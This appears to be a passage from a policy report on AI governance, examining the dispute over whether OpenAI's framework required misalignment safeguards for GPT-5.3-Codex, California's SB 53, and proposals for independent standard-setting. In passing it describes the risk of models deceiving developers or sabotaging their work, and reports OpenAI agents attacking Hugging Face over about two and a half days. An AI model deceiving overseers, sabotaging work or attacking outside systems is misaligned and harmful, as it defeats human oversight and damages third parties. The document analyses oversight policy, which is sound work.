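These safeguards address the risk that a misaligned model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work while they use it inside the company. OpenAI did not claim to have them fully in place. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on those safeguards. The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required the safeguards.

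OpenAI argued that it did not. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The critics thought a High rating alone was enough to require them.

| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
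|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| No | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| Nobody can tell | Safeguards required | Depends on who has to prove it |

The last row describes the actual situation fairly well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a public test of work in a computer terminal. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune that the model had not shown this ability in the substitute tests and that internal experts agreed.

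The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it failed some of the hardest attacks and solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in an outside company's test.

OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule that level out. It had no robust test that could rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated that ability as absent. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, the misalignment safeguards would probably have been necessary even on its own reading.

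OpenAI can fairly say that it disclosed the problem itself, on the day it published the card, and that a badly drafted sentence is not a deliberate breach. Requiring both abilities also makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long would struggle to sabotage anything important. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. OpenAI acknowledged that readers could have taken the framework to require the safeguards, and it published its narrower meaning only when the model was ready.

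No authority has publicly settled the matter. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model is released. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and applied it to its own product, whereas a commander who is unsure what a readiness rule means can ask the headquarters that wrote it.

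### Disputes after February

The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved newer models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it shows how quickly an exemption can stop applying to a company when it depends on something the company cannot yet measure.

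Several experts also thought the July models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. One version of that threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston acknowledged that the attack might not qualify if that wording requires the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating.

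A precise number does not prevent this kind of argument, because the company can still decide which models it covers. According to Gallagher, a week after xAI set its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out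 for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The choice of laws makes sense because a court can judge whether a company misled or endangered the public without deciding where High ends and Critical begins. Under SB 53, it might have to decide what OpenAI's framework means. But a suit for misleading or endangering the public usually comes after something has gone wrong, and a threshold should lead to safeguards before that.

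### Too early or too late?

Gallagher reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards and technical experts should take the lead. The history of AI testing supports him. If a law had required the biology tests used in 2023, companies would still have to run them, even though leading models now pass most of them and the results are no longer very informative.

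Congress made a milder version of this mistake when it passed a law requiring the Defense Department to report 19 readiness indicators. The department left out eight of them, and the law did not improve the indicators themselves.

Having no common definition also has drawbacks, because nobody can rank the companies' models by danger, and each company can resolve an ambiguity after seeing which answer it needs. These drawbacks become more serious as models become more capable, because a wrong reading then exposes more people to harm. A poor test can at least be replaced, if someone has the authority to do so quickly.

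Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. A similar body for AI could revise a test without waiting for new legislation, and the companies subject to the test would not control its wording. But the body would face the same shortage of independent experts as outside inspectors do.

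Some parts of a definition also go out of date more slowly than others. A test score may be useless within a year, but a rule about the baseline or the burden of proof can last through many generations of models. A law could set those rules now and leave the tests to experts. It could also require a company to publish its interpretation of a threshold before it tests a model, with any remaining ambiguity counting against the company, much as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Under that requirement, OpenAI would have had to clarify its wording before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex or else apply the safeguards. But the requirement would give companies another reason to promise very little, so it would work only if the law also set a minimum for what a framework must contain.
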